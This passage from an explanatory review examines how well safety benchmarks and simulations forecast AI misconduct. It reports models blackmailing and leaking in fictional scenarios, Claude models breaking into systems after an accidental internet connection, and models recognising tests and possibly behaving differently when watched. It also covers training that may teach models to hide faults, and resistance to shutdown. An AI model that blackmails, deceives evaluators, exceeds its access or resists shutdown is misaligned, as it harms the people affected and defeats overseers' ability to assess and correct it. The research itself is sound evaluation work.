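Anthropic's blackmail test also covered four of the models in PropensityBench. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash did badly on both tests. GPT-4o used the forbidden tool in PropensityBench far more often than Claude Sonnet 4, but it blackmailed in only 15 per cent of runs, compared with 79 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4. PropensityBench scores would therefore have helped a developer identify the two Gemini models as likely to blackmail, but would have misled the developer about which of the other two was more likely to do so.

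*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) made a larger comparison with other tests and found that three widely used tests of agent safety ranked the same 18 models differently. Llama 3.1 8B came first on a test of refusing harmful tasks and last on a measure of recognising harmless conduct. After allowing for the models' general knowledge, the researchers found no significant link between any of the tests and blackmail or leaking in fictional scenarios. The correlations were between 0.13 and 0.37, and with so few models the study could easily have missed a real link. The one strong correlation, 0.72, was between the test of harmful tasks and a test of resistance to prompts designed to defeat safety training. Both measure willingness to help with harmful requests, so each mostly predicted the behaviour it already measured.

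### Models that recognise a test

A forecast based on tests assumes that the model would behave the same way in real use. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether records of its own conduct came from tests. It labelled as tests 99 to 100 per cent of records from ordinary tests and 5 per cent of real conversations. It relied largely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested.

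Recognising a test does not always change what a model does. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a comparison in which compliance differed by more than 1 per cent in only five of 25 models, and another study in which mentioning the test had little effect on conduct. These findings are reassuring about common behaviour, but a difference of 1 per cent is still large for rare misconduct, since it would mean 100,000 cases in 10 million uses.

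Using real conversations removes most of the clues that a model is being tested, and in OpenAI's simulation the model showed signs of suspecting a test about as rarely as in real use. But this method can't be used for the most serious kinds of misconduct. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, points out that many dangers arise only in high-stakes tasks that developers probably do not yet give to models. A model could reasonably suspect a test from the task alone, however realistic the details.

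### Changes after the test

Users may also do things that no tester thought of. Jones and colleagues drew their small and large samples from the same source, so their accuracy figures apply to larger numbers of queries but not to different kinds of queries. When Williams and colleagues used less representative data, public conversations from 2023 and 2024 instead of recent private ones, the average error rose from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold. New tools could matter more. The break-ins by Claude models began with an accidental internet connection, which a forecast based on the intended set-up would not have covered.

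Models also change faster than people do, so evidence about one model may not hold for the next. OpenAI's study covered four successive models in about seven months, whereas an employee may stay in a job for decades. Among the first 21 models that Wang and colleagues tested, those with more general knowledge tended to behave worse in the blackmail and leaking scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44 between knowledge and good conduct. After they added newer models, the correlation was −0.16, although the change could be due to chance.

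Training can remove a warning sign without removing its cause. Chen and colleagues, who forecast misconduct from training data, warn that repeated safety training may teach a model to hide its faults. Claude Sonnet 4.5's misleadingly good result on a familiar blackmail test was a milder case. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* reports that one late stage of training did most to suppress unwanted traits, but that vectors from early training could still bring them out afterwards. An employer would face the same difficulty if it punished angry emails and then treated their absence as a sign of loyalty.

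Shared weaknesses undermine the rule of three. Suppose that a tester reaches 10,000 clean runs by repeating 100 situations 100 times each. If some situations nearly always cause misconduct and the rest never do, the tester has made only 100 independent observations, and the upper bound on the misconduct rate is 3 per cent, not 0.03 per cent. Copies of a model can also fail together after release, which a thousand employees seldom do. A model that averages one incident a day might cause none for months and then hundreds in an afternoon, when a faulty update to some popular software puts thousands of copies in the same situation.

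### One character or several

Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, make the best case that models have a stable structure researchers could use to predict their behaviour. They tested 24 models on 37 kinds of behaviour in 904 scenarios, many with conflicting instructions or growing pressure. Models that did well on one behaviour tended to do well on others, and a single factor explained 60 per cent of the variation. Petrova and Burden compare this factor to general intelligence and suggest that it might predict untested behaviour.

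*Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2026) supports a similar view from economics. Models' attitudes to risk carried over between settings much as people's do, and were more coherent in more capable models. If other traits follow the same pattern, forecasting should become easier as models become more capable. However, being willing to take risky bets is very different from being willing to leak secrets.

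Self-preservation, which matters most when a model faces replacement, was the only behaviour that did not rise with the others in Petrova and Burden's factor. General capability accounts for about half of the differences in the factor. The same AI judge scored every scenario, which could make the behaviours look more alike than they are. Petrova and Burden note that developers may simply train for all the good behaviours at once.

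Other studies find less consistency in how models behave. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) finds that it takes three factors to describe the results of eight safety tests on 134 models. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to how strictly a model refused requests. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), most of the seven safety tests failed to predict which models would learn harmful behaviour when trained with rewards. A test of flattery did predict it, but only where the model could earn rewards by guessing what the user wanted to hear. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) cites evidence that unclear instructions and small changes of wording explain much of models' reported resistance to being shut down.

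*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) raises a more fundamental objection. If a model's conduct can depend on anything that distinguishes tests from real use, two models could behave identically in any finite set of behavioural tests and differently afterwards. This rules out certainty, but forecasts can still be useful if they are right often enough, as OpenAI's were for several common kinds of misconduct.

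*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) takes a middle position, that measured tendencies can help to explain and predict conduct, but a tendency that matters in one situation may be irrelevant in another. This fits the evidence better than the idea that a model has a single good or bad character. OpenAI's forecasts worked best when the simulation closely matched real use, and the tests that Wang and colleagues compared agreed most closely when they measured nearly the same thing. Petrova and Burden propose a harder test of their own factor, comparing models' scores with incident reports and users' complaints after release.
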